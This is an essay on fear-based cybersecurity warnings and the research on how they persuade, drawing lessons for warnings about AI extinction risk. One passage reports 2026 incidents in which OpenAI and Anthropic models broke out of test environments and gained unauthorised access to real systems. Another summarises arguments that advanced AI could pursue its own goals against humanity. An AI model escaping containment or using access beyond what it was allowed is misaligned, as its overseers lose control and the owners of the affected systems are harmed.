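# Fear-Based Cybersecurity Messaging and Its Lessons for AI Risk Communication

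## Fear in security warnings and in AI warnings

Fear-based cybersecurity messaging is meant to make people protect computers, data and networks by describing what attackers will do to them if they don't. Governments, employers, journalists and security vendors have used it since at least the early 1990s, on posters and login screens, in speeches and in the news. Some people respond by installing the software or changing the password, while others agree with the warning but carry on as before.

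Since 2023, similar warnings have spread about artificial intelligence. Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have told the public that advanced AI could escape human control and might kill everyone. Security warnings have lost their force, and AI warnings may too. But a stolen password is very different from the end of the world, so the analogy may hold in some respects and fail in others. Relying on it requires testing each mechanism separately: how fear leads to action, how repetition affects an audience, how people react when they hear that harm is certain, and who profits from the alarm.

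### The parts of a frightening message

Suppose an IT department emails an office worker to say that criminals guessed three colleagues' passwords last month and sent one person's salary to their own bank account. The department warns that the worker could be next and asks them to switch on two-step login, which requires a code from their phone as well as their password. It explains that two-step login blocks most attacks of this sort and takes five minutes to set up, and that the help desk will sit with anyone who gets stuck.

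This is a fear appeal, a message that describes a threat in order to move people to a recommended action. It needs both the threat and the action. If the IT department had stopped after the stolen salary, it would have sent its staff a scary story without telling them what to do.

Security researchers mostly take their terms for the two halves from protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers put into its standard form in 1983. *Design Elements that Promote the use of Fake Website Detection Tools* (2013) summarizes the theory. A person who receives a warning makes a threat appraisal, judging how severe the harm is and how likely it is to reach them. For the office worker, the harm is a month's pay, and three colleagues in one month make it look fairly likely. The person also judges whether they can cope, which depends partly on believing that the recommended action works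 (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). The IT department tried to supply the first belief with "blocks most attacks" and the second with the help desk's offer.

People weigh efficacy against the response cost, meaning the time, money and trouble that the protective action takes. The email mentions only five minutes of setup, but the worker may also count reaching for the phone at every login for years, and trouble logging in whenever the phone is at home. A sender who counts only the setup won't understand why sensible people ignore the advice.

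Protective behaviour is what people do to reduce a risk, as opposed to what they intend or say. Suppose 200 staff receive an email urging them to switch on two-step login, and 150 of them say in a survey the next day that they will. A month later, login records show 60 accounts using it. The difference of 90 is the intention-behaviour gap, and a researcher who relied only on the survey would have reported a success. Security awareness campaigns often fail to change behaviour, according to *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), which draws on earlier work by Bada, Sasse and Nurse.

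FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", means alarming claims that the listener cannot check, often used to sell something. For example, in July 2023 *Cybercrime Magazine*, which belongs to the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $8 trillion that year, and marketers repeated the figure widely. When SecurityWeek's *Beyond the Hype* asked the firm's founder how he had arrived at it, he offered no further explanation. A former Google product head pointed out that the sum was about the size of the German and Japanese economies combined. The figure might still be right if one counts enough indirect losses, but nobody outside the firm can tell. The office worker is better placed, because she can ask the three colleagues down the corridor.

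### Security warnings since 1991

The first great computer scare was over the Michelangelo virus, which spread through infected disks and was due to destroy the data on every infected machine on 6 March 1992, the artist's birthday. News agencies carried an estimate that up to 5 million computers were at risk. Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't* traces the figure to John McAfee, who sold antivirus software and later protested that he had given reporters a range, "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a consulting group, had told reporters to expect 10,000 at most. On the day, reporters looking for victims found a few thousand. McAfee later estimated that there were 10,000 victims, by counting those who telephoned him and guessing that they made up 5 percent of the total.

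Some of those involved drew the opposite lesson. John Schneidawind, a *USA Today* reporter, held that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the publicity. This is hard to refute, because little damage follows either a warning that worked or one that nobody needed. Rutstein's low forecast is evidence against his claim but doesn't disprove it. The same dispute arises over warnings about any rare disaster.

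The security analyst Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and the phrase, usually with "cyber" in place of "electronic", was still in use two decades later. Its best-known use came in October 2012, in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech that Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, gave to business executives aboard an old aircraft carrier in New York. He called the present "a pre-9/11 moment" and said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies and shut down the power grid, perhaps all at once and alongside a physical attack. As evidence he cited the Shamoon virus, which had wrecked more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company two months earlier.

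*An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, an early sceptical article in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that the predicted attacks remained only scenarios. The communication scholars Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton later traced the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" from 1991 to 2016. Their study, *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, found that the phrase's meaning barely changed in those 25 years. It also found that government officials did most to keep the phrase in use, and that news media repeated their claims uncritically, although the officials were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. The Russian operations against the 2016 US presidential election took a quite different form. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that years of focusing on power stations had drawn the country's attention away from this kind of threat.

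That charge is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows what a less frightened government would have noticed. The fear also had some basis. Lawson and Middleton themselves grant that the security of infrastructure is a real concern, and in December 2015 hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. This was the kind of harm officials had predicted, but on a much smaller scale.

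In the 2010s, the news began to report the kinds of harm that security warnings had predicted, though in more ordinary forms. Thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013 and the personal records of roughly 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. These headlines reported harm already done, often to the reader's own data, and readers could do little in response because they had no control over the companies' security. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, caused damage that the public could see. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. In May 2021, an attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline led it to shut its main line, and petrol stations across the American Southeast ran out of fuel. By then, security speakers routinely described attacks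 as a matter of "not if but when".

### AI warnings since 2023

Public warnings about AI have a much shorter history, though specialists have long been worried. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, which its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented as the work of a historic coalition. The statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who were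 themselves building advanced AI systems.

Specialists call the danger in that sentence existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. They distinguish it from proximate harms, which are harms from AI that people already experience or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

Several warnings came from people leaving AI companies. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A year later Jan Leike, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that had worked on AI risk for two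 decades, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is bleaker than most security slogans, though its warning is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's methods grow AI systems without giving anyone control over what goals the systems develop, so a system far more capable than humans would pursue its own aims and destroy humanity in the process. They want an international agreement to halt the development of such systems.

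Warnings about AI have become more frequent in 2026, and more of them have come from people inside AI companies. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, saying that "the world is in peril". In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September another departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 100 million views within days.

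Few of these messages included anything for ordinary readers to do. The 2023 letter was a request to laboratories, the 2026 letter was a request to the US government, and the one-sentence statement did not specify who should do what.

### Where the two cases differ

An office worker who switches on two-step login is safer that afternoon, whatever her colleagues do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes how, after Coxon's post, a friend who works as an arts reporter asked roughly what one person could do about superintelligence. Forlini found no answer in the post. Coxon's main appeal was to fellow researchers at the laboratories. Other people on social media suggested calling one's legislators, which is probably the closest the public has come to getting an instruction.

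Calling a legislator is easy, so self-efficacy is no great obstacle, but response efficacy is. The call achieves nothing unless many others also call, the legislature passes a law, the law restrains the companies, and companies abroad accept a similar restraint. Doubt about any one of these steps is enough to make the effort look pointless. Economists would add that citizens who stay at home get the same protection as those who campaign, and so have a reason to leave the work to others. The response cost also extends beyond the caller. A phone call takes a few minutes, but if the campaign succeeds and AI slows down, everyone is affected, for instance by medicines that arrive later.

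This contrast between acting alone and acting together is real, but it does not exactly match the divide between cybersecurity and AI. WannaCry spread by itself from one unpatched machine to the next, so each owner's carelessness endangered strangers, while people can protect themselves against some proximate harms of AI. For example, a family can agree on a password to guard against callers who imitate a relative's voice. Panetta ended his 2012 speech by asking the executives to secure their own networks and Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, for which he said there was "no substitute". The bill failed in the Senate the next month. Warnings about existential risk therefore resemble an official's call for a law more than an email about passwords. Most experiments on frightening security messages concern emails, passwords and software, so they are an uncertain guide to what moves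 voters.

The evidence for the two kinds of threat also differs. Known attacks harm computer users all the time, so a person can judge the danger from colleagues' experiences, bank statements or the news. Extinction from AI could hardly be more severe, but it has never happened, so its likelihood has to be judged from arguments and experts' personal estimates, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which other experts dispute.

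Some of what the AI warnings describe, however, has already happened. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards. Forlini notes that the target in the OpenAI case was the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People warning about AI now cite these incidents as Panetta cited Shamoon in his speech, using a real event of limited harm as evidence for a far larger one. The incidents are good evidence that capable models can get past the barriers around them and do things their makers had not authorised. People who accept these facts still disagree widely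 about how much they add to the probability of extinction.

Security forecasters and people who warn of extinction from AI also differ in whether they can get credit for being right. By 7 March 1992 everyone could see whose forecasts about the Michelangelo virus had been more accurate. A person who says that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade can likewise turn out to have been too pessimistic, but if the prediction comes true, no one will be left to give them credit. Forecasters of extinction can therefore lose credibility over their main claim but cannot gain it, so they have to earn trust through smaller predictions that can be checked earlier, such as that models will break out of their test environments.

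It is also harder to measure whether a warning about AI has worked. An IT department can check its login records and count the accounts that use two-step login. For AI, the protective behaviour would be votes, letters, donations and hours of campaigning, spread over years and hard to separate from people's other reasons for voting as they do. Researchers can more easily collect opinions. But a poll in which most people favour rules for AI records what people say rather than what they do, as did the survey in which 150 employees said they would switch on two-step login.

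## How a frightening message leads to action or to avoidance

An office worker who reads an email about a colleague's stolen salary can ease her worry by turning on two-step login, or by deciding that thieves only catch careless people and deleting the email. Only two-step login protects her pay. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1950s to find out which of these reactions a frightening message produces.

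Most of this research draws on two theories. In protection motivation theory, readers add up their reasons for acting. In the extended parallel process model, readers past a tipping point deal with their own fear instead of the danger. The theories differ on what happens when a message makes the threat scarier but leaves the remedy vague.

### Protection motivation theory

In the first version of his theory, from 1975, Ronald Rogers multiplied three beliefs: how severe the threat is, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response works (response efficacy). Newcastle University's guide to the theory explains that motivation therefore falls to zero if any one of the three does, so someone who is certain that the advice is useless won't follow it, however frightened they are.

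Rogers's 1983 revision added self-efficacy, response cost and the rewards of carrying on as before. It also let researchers test each belief separately, so one can write it as a simple sum:

- Threat appraisal = severity + likelihood − rewards of carrying on as before
- Coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response cost
- Protection motivation = threat appraisal + coping appraisal

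Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021) explain in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research* that the rewards of unsafe behavior may be private, such as a smoker's enjoyment of cigarettes, or social, such as the approval of friends who smoke. Response cost also covers the effort of breaking a habit. With passwords, rewards are hard to separate from response costs, because the appeal of using one easy password everywhere is largely that it avoids the trouble of remembering twenty.

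Fear plays only a minor part in the theory. A frightened reader may judge the harm to be more severe, but a calm reader who holds the right beliefs should protect themselves just as well. Rogers had in mind actions that people take long after the warning, when the fear may have gone, such as taking a pill every day. Readers do need a minimum level of concern, or they won't consider the remedy.

Rogers did not believe the sum's literal implication that more threat always means more motivation, even for a reader who has no idea what to do. In 1983 he and James Maddux described a boomerang effect, in which a bigger threat may make people feel helpless when they can't carry out the protective action, and push them towards denial, wishful thinking or fatalism.

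### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built her 1992 model around that kind of reaction. She combined Rogers's theory with Howard Leventhal's earlier theory that people respond to a danger and to their own fear through separate processes.

In Witte's model, readers first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or seems to concern other people, they lose interest and never consider the remedy. If it seems serious, they become frightened and start to consider what they could do. Those who think the remedy works and that they can manage it go on to control the danger. Those who doubt either point are still afraid, so they control their fear instead. For vaccines, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, controlling the danger includes looking for information and planning to get the injection,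 while controlling the fear includes avoiding the subject, playing down the risk and rejecting the message.

A person who is controlling their fear may have understood the warning well. Because they believe the threat is real, a scarier second warning gives them more fear to control, and so more reason to avoid the subject. Security researchers have rarely looked for this effect. Of the 67 security papers that Haag and colleagues reviewed, 6 percent examined reactions such as avoidance or denial.

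### A stolen password, with and without instructions

Suppose an online shop tells its customers that thieves have stolen their passwords and are trying them on email and bank accounts. One version of the message ends by asking customers to take appropriate steps to protect themselves. The other asks them to change their email password first and their bank password next, explains how to do both, and says it takes ten minutes. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for a customer who uses the same password everywhere.

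| | Vague advice | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 8 | 8 |
| Likelihood | 7 | 7 |
| Rewards of keeping the old password | 3 | 3 |
| Response efficacy | 3 | 9 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 9 |
| Response cost | 5 | 3 |
| **Rogers's sum** | **14** | **27** |
| **Witte's comparison** | **threat 15, efficacy 7** | **threat 15, efficacy 18** |

In Rogers's additive model, clear instructions nearly double the customer's motivation, while in Witte's model they change the kind of reaction she has. With vague advice, the threat far exceeds her efficacy, so she controls her fear, perhaps by telling herself that thieves wouldn't bother with an account as small as hers. With clear instructions, her efficacy exceeds the threat, and she changes her passwords.

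Now suppose the shop rewrites the message to sound worse, raising severity from 8 to 10. Rogers's sum goes up by 2 for both versions. In Witte's model, the extra alarm drives the customer with vague advice further into avoidance but still helps the customer with clear instructions, because her efficacy of 18 remains above the threat of 17. Rogers's 1975 model, which multiplies severity, likelihood and response efficacy, falls in between. The extra alarm adds 126 points with clear instructions and only 42 with vague advice. It would add nothing for a customer who thought the advice useless, but it never lowers the score.

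Witte's model has no agreed scale for comparing threat with efficacy, so researchers cannot predict when readers will switch from action to avoidance. This makes almost any result easy to explain afterwards. If a frightening message worked, researchers can conclude that its readers felt able to act. A fair test has to vary threat and efficacy separately, and few experiments have done so.

### What the experiments found on average

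A meta-analysis pools many experiments by converting their results to one unit. The usual unit in this field is *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If a frightening message has an effect of *d* = 0.3, about 62 of every 100 people who read it will score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50 if it had no effect.

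Three large meta-analyses found that frightening messages persuade people a little. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, averaged whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each experiment had measured, and found an effect of 0.29. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) left out attitudes and found an effect of 0.31, from 158 comparisons and 19,736 people.

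The last two figures are not fully independent, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both studies and the second started from the first one's list of experiments. The evidence is also narrow. Participants in the 2015 study were about 23 years old on average, and four in five messages in the 2022 study dealt with health.

Effects also vary widely around the average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. Witte and Allen had earlier found the greatest change in behaviour when strong fear was combined with high efficacy, and the most defensive reactions when strong fear was combined with low efficacy. But they counted a message as high in efficacy if it argued that the remedy works, that the reader could carry it out, or both, so their final analysis can't show which of these mattered.

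Bigsby and Albarracín set out to separate the effects of response efficacy and self-efficacy. Messages explaining that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that did not address this. Assurances that the reader could carry out the action made no difference; the effect was 0.29 with them and 0.31 without. This is an odd result for both theories, which treat self-efficacy as equally important. Bigsby and Albarracín then looked only at the 15 papers in which researchers had varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. Adding information about response efficacy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and adding both kinds raised them by 0.81, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

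Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one of the 84 papers varied information about self-efficacy on its own, and telling people that a task is easy is a weak way to make them feel capable of it. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues of programmes that succeeded in raising people's confidence. Programmes that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, compared with 0.98 for those that raised both beliefs, though each figure rests on eight studies or fewer. The help desk in the IT department's email may therefore do more good than the email's promise that the task will be easy.

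The finding on response efficacy matters more for warnings about AI, because the main obstacle to calling a legislator is doubt that the call will achieve anything.

#### One-time and repeated actions

The kind of action requested matters about as much as whether the message includes an efficacy statement. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages asking for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for messages asking for a repeated one, such as exercising. Switching on two-step login is close to a one-time action, while checking the sender of every email and campaigning for a law are repeated ones.

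This comparison is between separate experiments, and none of them randomly assigned readers to a message about vaccination or one about exercise. Those messages differ in many ways besides how often the reader must act. The result fits common sense, since acting once takes less effort than acting repeatedly, but it does not prove that the number of repetitions explains the gap.

#### The amount of fear

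Frightening people more may not make up for a demanding request. Tannenbaum and colleagues examined 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05, with a range of uncertainty from −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that, beyond some point, more fear probably adds nothing. The range is wide enough that extra fear could still help or hurt modestly.

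Bigsby and Albarracín note that in newer experiments, which follow the same person through several levels of fear, persuasion rises with fear at first and then falls. This pattern is closer to Witte's tipping point than anything in the older comparisons between groups. There are still too few of these experiments to pool their results.

Researchers who try to frighten people usually succeed, but persuading them is harder. Of the 248 samples Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, 71 included a question about fear, and people who had seen the stronger message reported much more fear (*d* = 1.00). Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, likewise found that messages about dangerous driving greatly increased reported fear. Yet across 27 samples on driving safety, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect on attitudes, intentions and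 behaviour of only 0.11, and the true effect could easily be zero.

Mentioning death did not reliably make a message more or less effective. On the day people read them, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not, but Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the two as equal because the uncertainty was large.

#### Threats that people share

Most of the experiments concern harm to the reader's own body, and the effects are weaker for other topics. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.06 for messages about environmental and social problems. The second figure comes from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. Low response efficacy would explain the difference, since a reader can book a cancer screening but can't clean a river alone. However, no one designed these experiments to test that. Tannenbaum and colleagues,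 who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, so these messages may affect what people think more than what they are willing to do. The environmental and social messages are probably a better guide to warnings about extinction from AI than the cancer messages.

### The dispute over threat without efficacy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argued in *Threatening communication* that most of the experiments behind these averages could not show whether fear can work. One of them explained on the blog Sciencer (2016) that testing this requires researchers to threaten people and also strengthen their confidence that they can remove the threat. The 2013 paper therefore included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and six studies qualified.

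In those six studies, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Peters and colleagues advised using threats only after a pilot study has shown that the programme raises efficacy. Their result is also evidence against leaving fear out, since clear instructions did not change the behaviour of people who saw no danger.

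Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, went further, arguing that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances", that people with low efficacy react defensively, and that the existing evidence does not support positive effects. Several researchers replied in the same journal. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, cited recent evidence that picture warnings reduce smoking. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, agreed that behaviour is the most important thing to change, but disagreed about how researchers can show causation and how much self-efficacy smokers have.

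The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest, and neither denied that a frightening message works better when readers believe they can act. In the University of Illinois' announcement of the 2015 results, *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín called the effect small, warned that fear is not a cure-all and suggested that training people in the skills they need would probably work better.

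Theories of fear appeals disagree about what happens when readers don't believe they can act. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished a weak hypothesis, that frightening messages without efficacy statements are less effective, from a strong one, that they backfire. Their data support the weak hypothesis, since messages without such statements still had a positive effect size of 0.21. They also found no condition under which frightening messages made things worse.

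This is strong evidence about what messages contain but weaker evidence about people who feel helpless. As Witte and Allen observed, readers who get no information about efficacy rely on their experience and existing beliefs. A smoker who reads a terrifying warning with no advice still knows that quitting would help. Many of the people behind the figure of 0.21 may have had high efficacy before the experiment began. Peters and colleagues did examine low efficacy itself, but six studies are weak support for a general rule, and an earlier meta-analysis by Natascha de Hoog and colleagues (2007) found no reliable evidence that threat and response efficacy strengthen each other.

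The most direct test of backfiring would be to frighten people and then tell them that the remedy is difficult and doesn't work. Bigsby and Albarracín found only eight such comparisons, with 543 people, partly because researchers consider it unethical to lower people's confidence in a protective action. The effect was still slightly positive (0.17). They suggest that the frightening messages may have been more persuasive than the comparison messages in other ways.

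A warning without a remedy probably does less good than one with a remedy, but it has not been proven that such a warning usually does harm. Unlike the smoker, a person who reads that AI may cause human extinction has no familiar remedy to fall back on, so the figure of 0.21 probably overstates how well warnings of that kind work.

Campaigners may not notice when their messages provoke defensive reactions, and those who rely on intuition will tend to choose the scarier draft. Ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Reactions to threatening health messages*, asked people to predict how readers would respond to health booklets that other researchers had already tested. Participants correctly predicted that the more threatening booklets would cause more anxiety. They also expected readers to rate those booklets more highly and to see the risk as greater, but in the original tests readers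 had rated them lower and seen the risk as smaller.

### From intention to behaviour

Rogers held that intentions are the best measure of protection motivation, and most researchers who use his theory have followed him. Asking people what they plan to do costs little, and they can answer minutes after reading the message. But people do not always act on their intentions (the intention-behaviour gap), so researchers who measure only intentions will overestimate how much a message changes behaviour.

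Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran measured the gap between intention and behaviour in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). They pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, a change in intention of *d* = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of *d* = 0.36, a little over half as large.

If the same proportion held for frightening messages, an effect of 0.3 on intentions would shrink to about 0.16 on behaviour. Of every 100 people who saw the message, 56 would then be above the average of those who hadn't, compared with 62 for an effect of 0.3. This estimate is rough because the proportion may depend on the action. The results that Witte and Allen pooled show a smaller drop. After Bigsby and Albarracín converted them to the common unit, messages with information about response efficacy had an effect of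 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour. However, some experiments measure behaviour by asking participants whether they acted, and people who have just agreed with a warning have an obvious reason to say yes. Experiments that use medical records avoid this problem.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* is a review of 54 articles, most of them from 2020 to 2024. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. That study's researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, either with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups got vaccinated at similar rates.

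## Frightening messages tested on computer users

Researchers can test a warning about weak passwords by measuring the strength of the next password a reader types, while testing a warning about tetanus requires going through vaccination records. Security researchers should therefore know more than health researchers about what people do after a scare, but most have only asked computer users what they intend to do.

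### The spyware email

Johnston and Warkentin (2010), in *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*, ran one of the first experiments with frightening security messages, on staff and students at an American university. They wrote an email in the name of the university's IT office about spyware, software that can install itself on a computer without the owner's consent. They claimed that 91 percent of home PCs had it, that antivirus software was "useless" against it and that it could lead to fraud or identity theft. They then recommended anti-spyware software that readers could get free from the university's website, describing it as proven, automatic and easy to install.

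The main group of 215 people filled in a questionnaire before and after reading the email. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings rose from 3.60 to 3.93 for how severe an infection would be and from 3.23 to 3.69 for how likely it was. They also gained confidence in the software (3.72 to 4.08) and in their own ability to use it (3.54 to 3.75). As checks, one group of 30 answered both questionnaires without reading the email, and another group of 30 read the email without having seen the first questionnaire.

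The experiment measured whether participants intended to use anti-spyware software, through ratings of statements such as "I plan to use anti-spyware software in the next 3 months", but not whether they installed it. Johnston and Warkentin used correlations among the answers to infer what influenced these intentions. People had stronger intentions if they thought the software worked, found it easy to use and believed that others expected them to use it, which was the strongest predictor. People who thought spyware was more severe had less confidence in the software and in their ability to use it. A scarier email could therefore backfire, because in Witte's model frightened people who lack this confidence turn to avoidance.

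A replication with a different audience did not find the link between severity and low confidence. In *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*, which reused the original's title, Samtani, Zhu and Yu (2019) gave the same questions and a nearly identical email to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Among the 206 workers in the main group, those who thought spyware was more severe had more confidence in the software and in themselves. The email did not raise their confidence in using the software. The two samples differ in many ways, so it is unclear which result is more typical. In both, people who felt able to use the software had stronger intentions to use it.

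The email gave no source for the figure of 91 percent, so that part of the message was FUD, although the remedy was free.

### Repeated warnings about backups

*What Do Systems Users Have to Fear?* (Boss, Galletta and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the security studies based on protection motivation theory and found only one that used fear appeals as an experimental treatment. Almost none had measured fear, and none had measured what people did. Boss and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a long study of data backups and a short one of anti-malware software.

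In the backup study, researchers sent warnings three times over several months. According to the summary in *Short-term and Long-term Effects of Fear Appeals in Improving Compliance* (Mwagwabi, McGill and Dixon, 2018), repeated explicit warnings improved people's behaviour more than a single, less explicit warning. The greater improvement could therefore have come from the repetition, the more explicit wording or both.

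Mwagwabi and colleagues raise two more doubts about the backup study. Boss and colleagues may have measured behaviour while the warnings were still arriving, in which case their results don't show whether people would have kept making backups once the warnings stopped. They also varied only the threat, not the advice on coping with it.

### Passwords six weeks after a warning

Mwagwabi and colleagues studied how long the effect of a single warning lasts, since many organisations train their staff only once a year. A recruiting company drew participants from across the United States in proportions matching the census, and the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 419 people who gave usable answers averaged 44 years old, about two decades older than the typical participant in the health experiments.

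One group read about how common and harmful password attacks are and how to prevent them. They also learned to build a password from the first letters of a memorable sentence and answered questions about what they had read. The other group received none of this. Everyone then created a password for returning to the survey website.

Mwagwabi and colleagues measured the strength of these passwords in bits:

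- Strength = number of characters × log₂(number of possible characters)

A standard keyboard has 94 printable characters, and log₂ 94 is about 6.56, so a password of nine characters drawn from the whole keyboard has about 59 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords an attacker has to consider. The trained group averaged 41.8 bits and the untrained group 37.9, a difference equivalent to about 15 times as many possible passwords. But the formula treats every character as random, so it gives "Monkey12!" the same 59 bits as nine random characters, although attackers try common words first.

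Training changed people's intentions far more than their passwords. Trained people's intention to follow password guidelines averaged 6.22 on a seven-point scale, against 5.29 for the others, an effect of about *d* = 0.8. The effect on password strength was about 0.2. Behaviour therefore changed about a quarter as much as intention, compared with a little over half as much in Webb and Sheeran's pooled experiments. One reason may be that few people care about a password for a survey website.

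Six weeks later, 194 people gave Mwagwabi and colleagues usable answers about their intentions. The trained group now averaged 5.42 and the untrained group 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is rough because more than half of the original participants were missing from this comparison, but it gives no sign that the training still had an effect.

A strong password stays strong after its owner has forgotten the warning, so fading intentions matter more for advice that people have to follow each time they open a new account. The experiment can't show how much of the early gain came from fear, because the trained group received both warnings and practical instruction, while the untrained group received neither.

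### Threats and instructions for breach victims

In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Americans for an email address and looked it up in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of stolen login details. They then told each participant about a real breach that had exposed one of their passwords and recommended changing it.

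The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received only the recommendation. The second also read a threat text, which explained that criminals might impersonate them or buy things in their name, and that automated programs try stolen passwords on hundreds of accounts whether or not the owner is a promising target. Instead of the threat text, the third group read instructions with a link to the website, a list of steps and an assurance that the change takes only a few minutes. The fourth group read both texts.

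The main survey had 1,386 participants, and 1,175 of them answered a second survey two weeks later.

| Text added to the recommendation | Intended to change the password | Said two weeks later that they had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Threat | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Threat and instructions | 62.3% | 31.1% |

Across all four groups, 63 percent intended to change the password and 27 percent reported doing so. This is the largest gap in the table, and none of the texts came close to closing it.

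When Zou and colleagues tested all four groups together, the differences in intentions and in reported password changes were small enough to be due to chance. They had also planned to compare each text with the plain recommendation, and two of those six comparisons passed the usual statistical threshold, which they did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The threat text alone raised intentions, and the two texts together raised reported changes. Zou and colleagues describe readers of both texts as 1.54 times more likely to change their password, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentage who reported a change was 1.37 times as high as in the group given the plain recommendation, or about eight more people in every hundred.

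The advantage of the combined text also depends on who answered the second survey. Of the 350 people who read both texts, 283 answered it, compared with 304 of the 339 who read only the threat. If none of those who skipped the survey changed their password, about 25 percent of people in each of these groups changed theirs, compared with 23 percent of those given only instructions and 19 percent of those given the plain recommendation. Adding some text probably helped a little, but the trial can't show which text helped most.

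The experiment was also a poor test of self-efficacy, because people who read the instructions did not feel more able to change their password than the others, or expect it to be less trouble. The threat text strengthened readers' belief that changing the password would protect them, although Zou and colleagues had not written it for that purpose. Perhaps people see the point of a new password more clearly once they know how criminals use the old one.

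Many of those who did nothing had good reasons. The breaches were five years old on average, half of the participants rated the account as very unimportant, and 87 percent logged in once a year or less. The breach that participants saw most often was at Zynga, a games company. Some people could not find an account to log in to. Those who had used the same password elsewhere had more to lose and were more likely to intend to change it, but Zou and colleagues found no sign that they were more likely to do so.

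### What the pooled studies show

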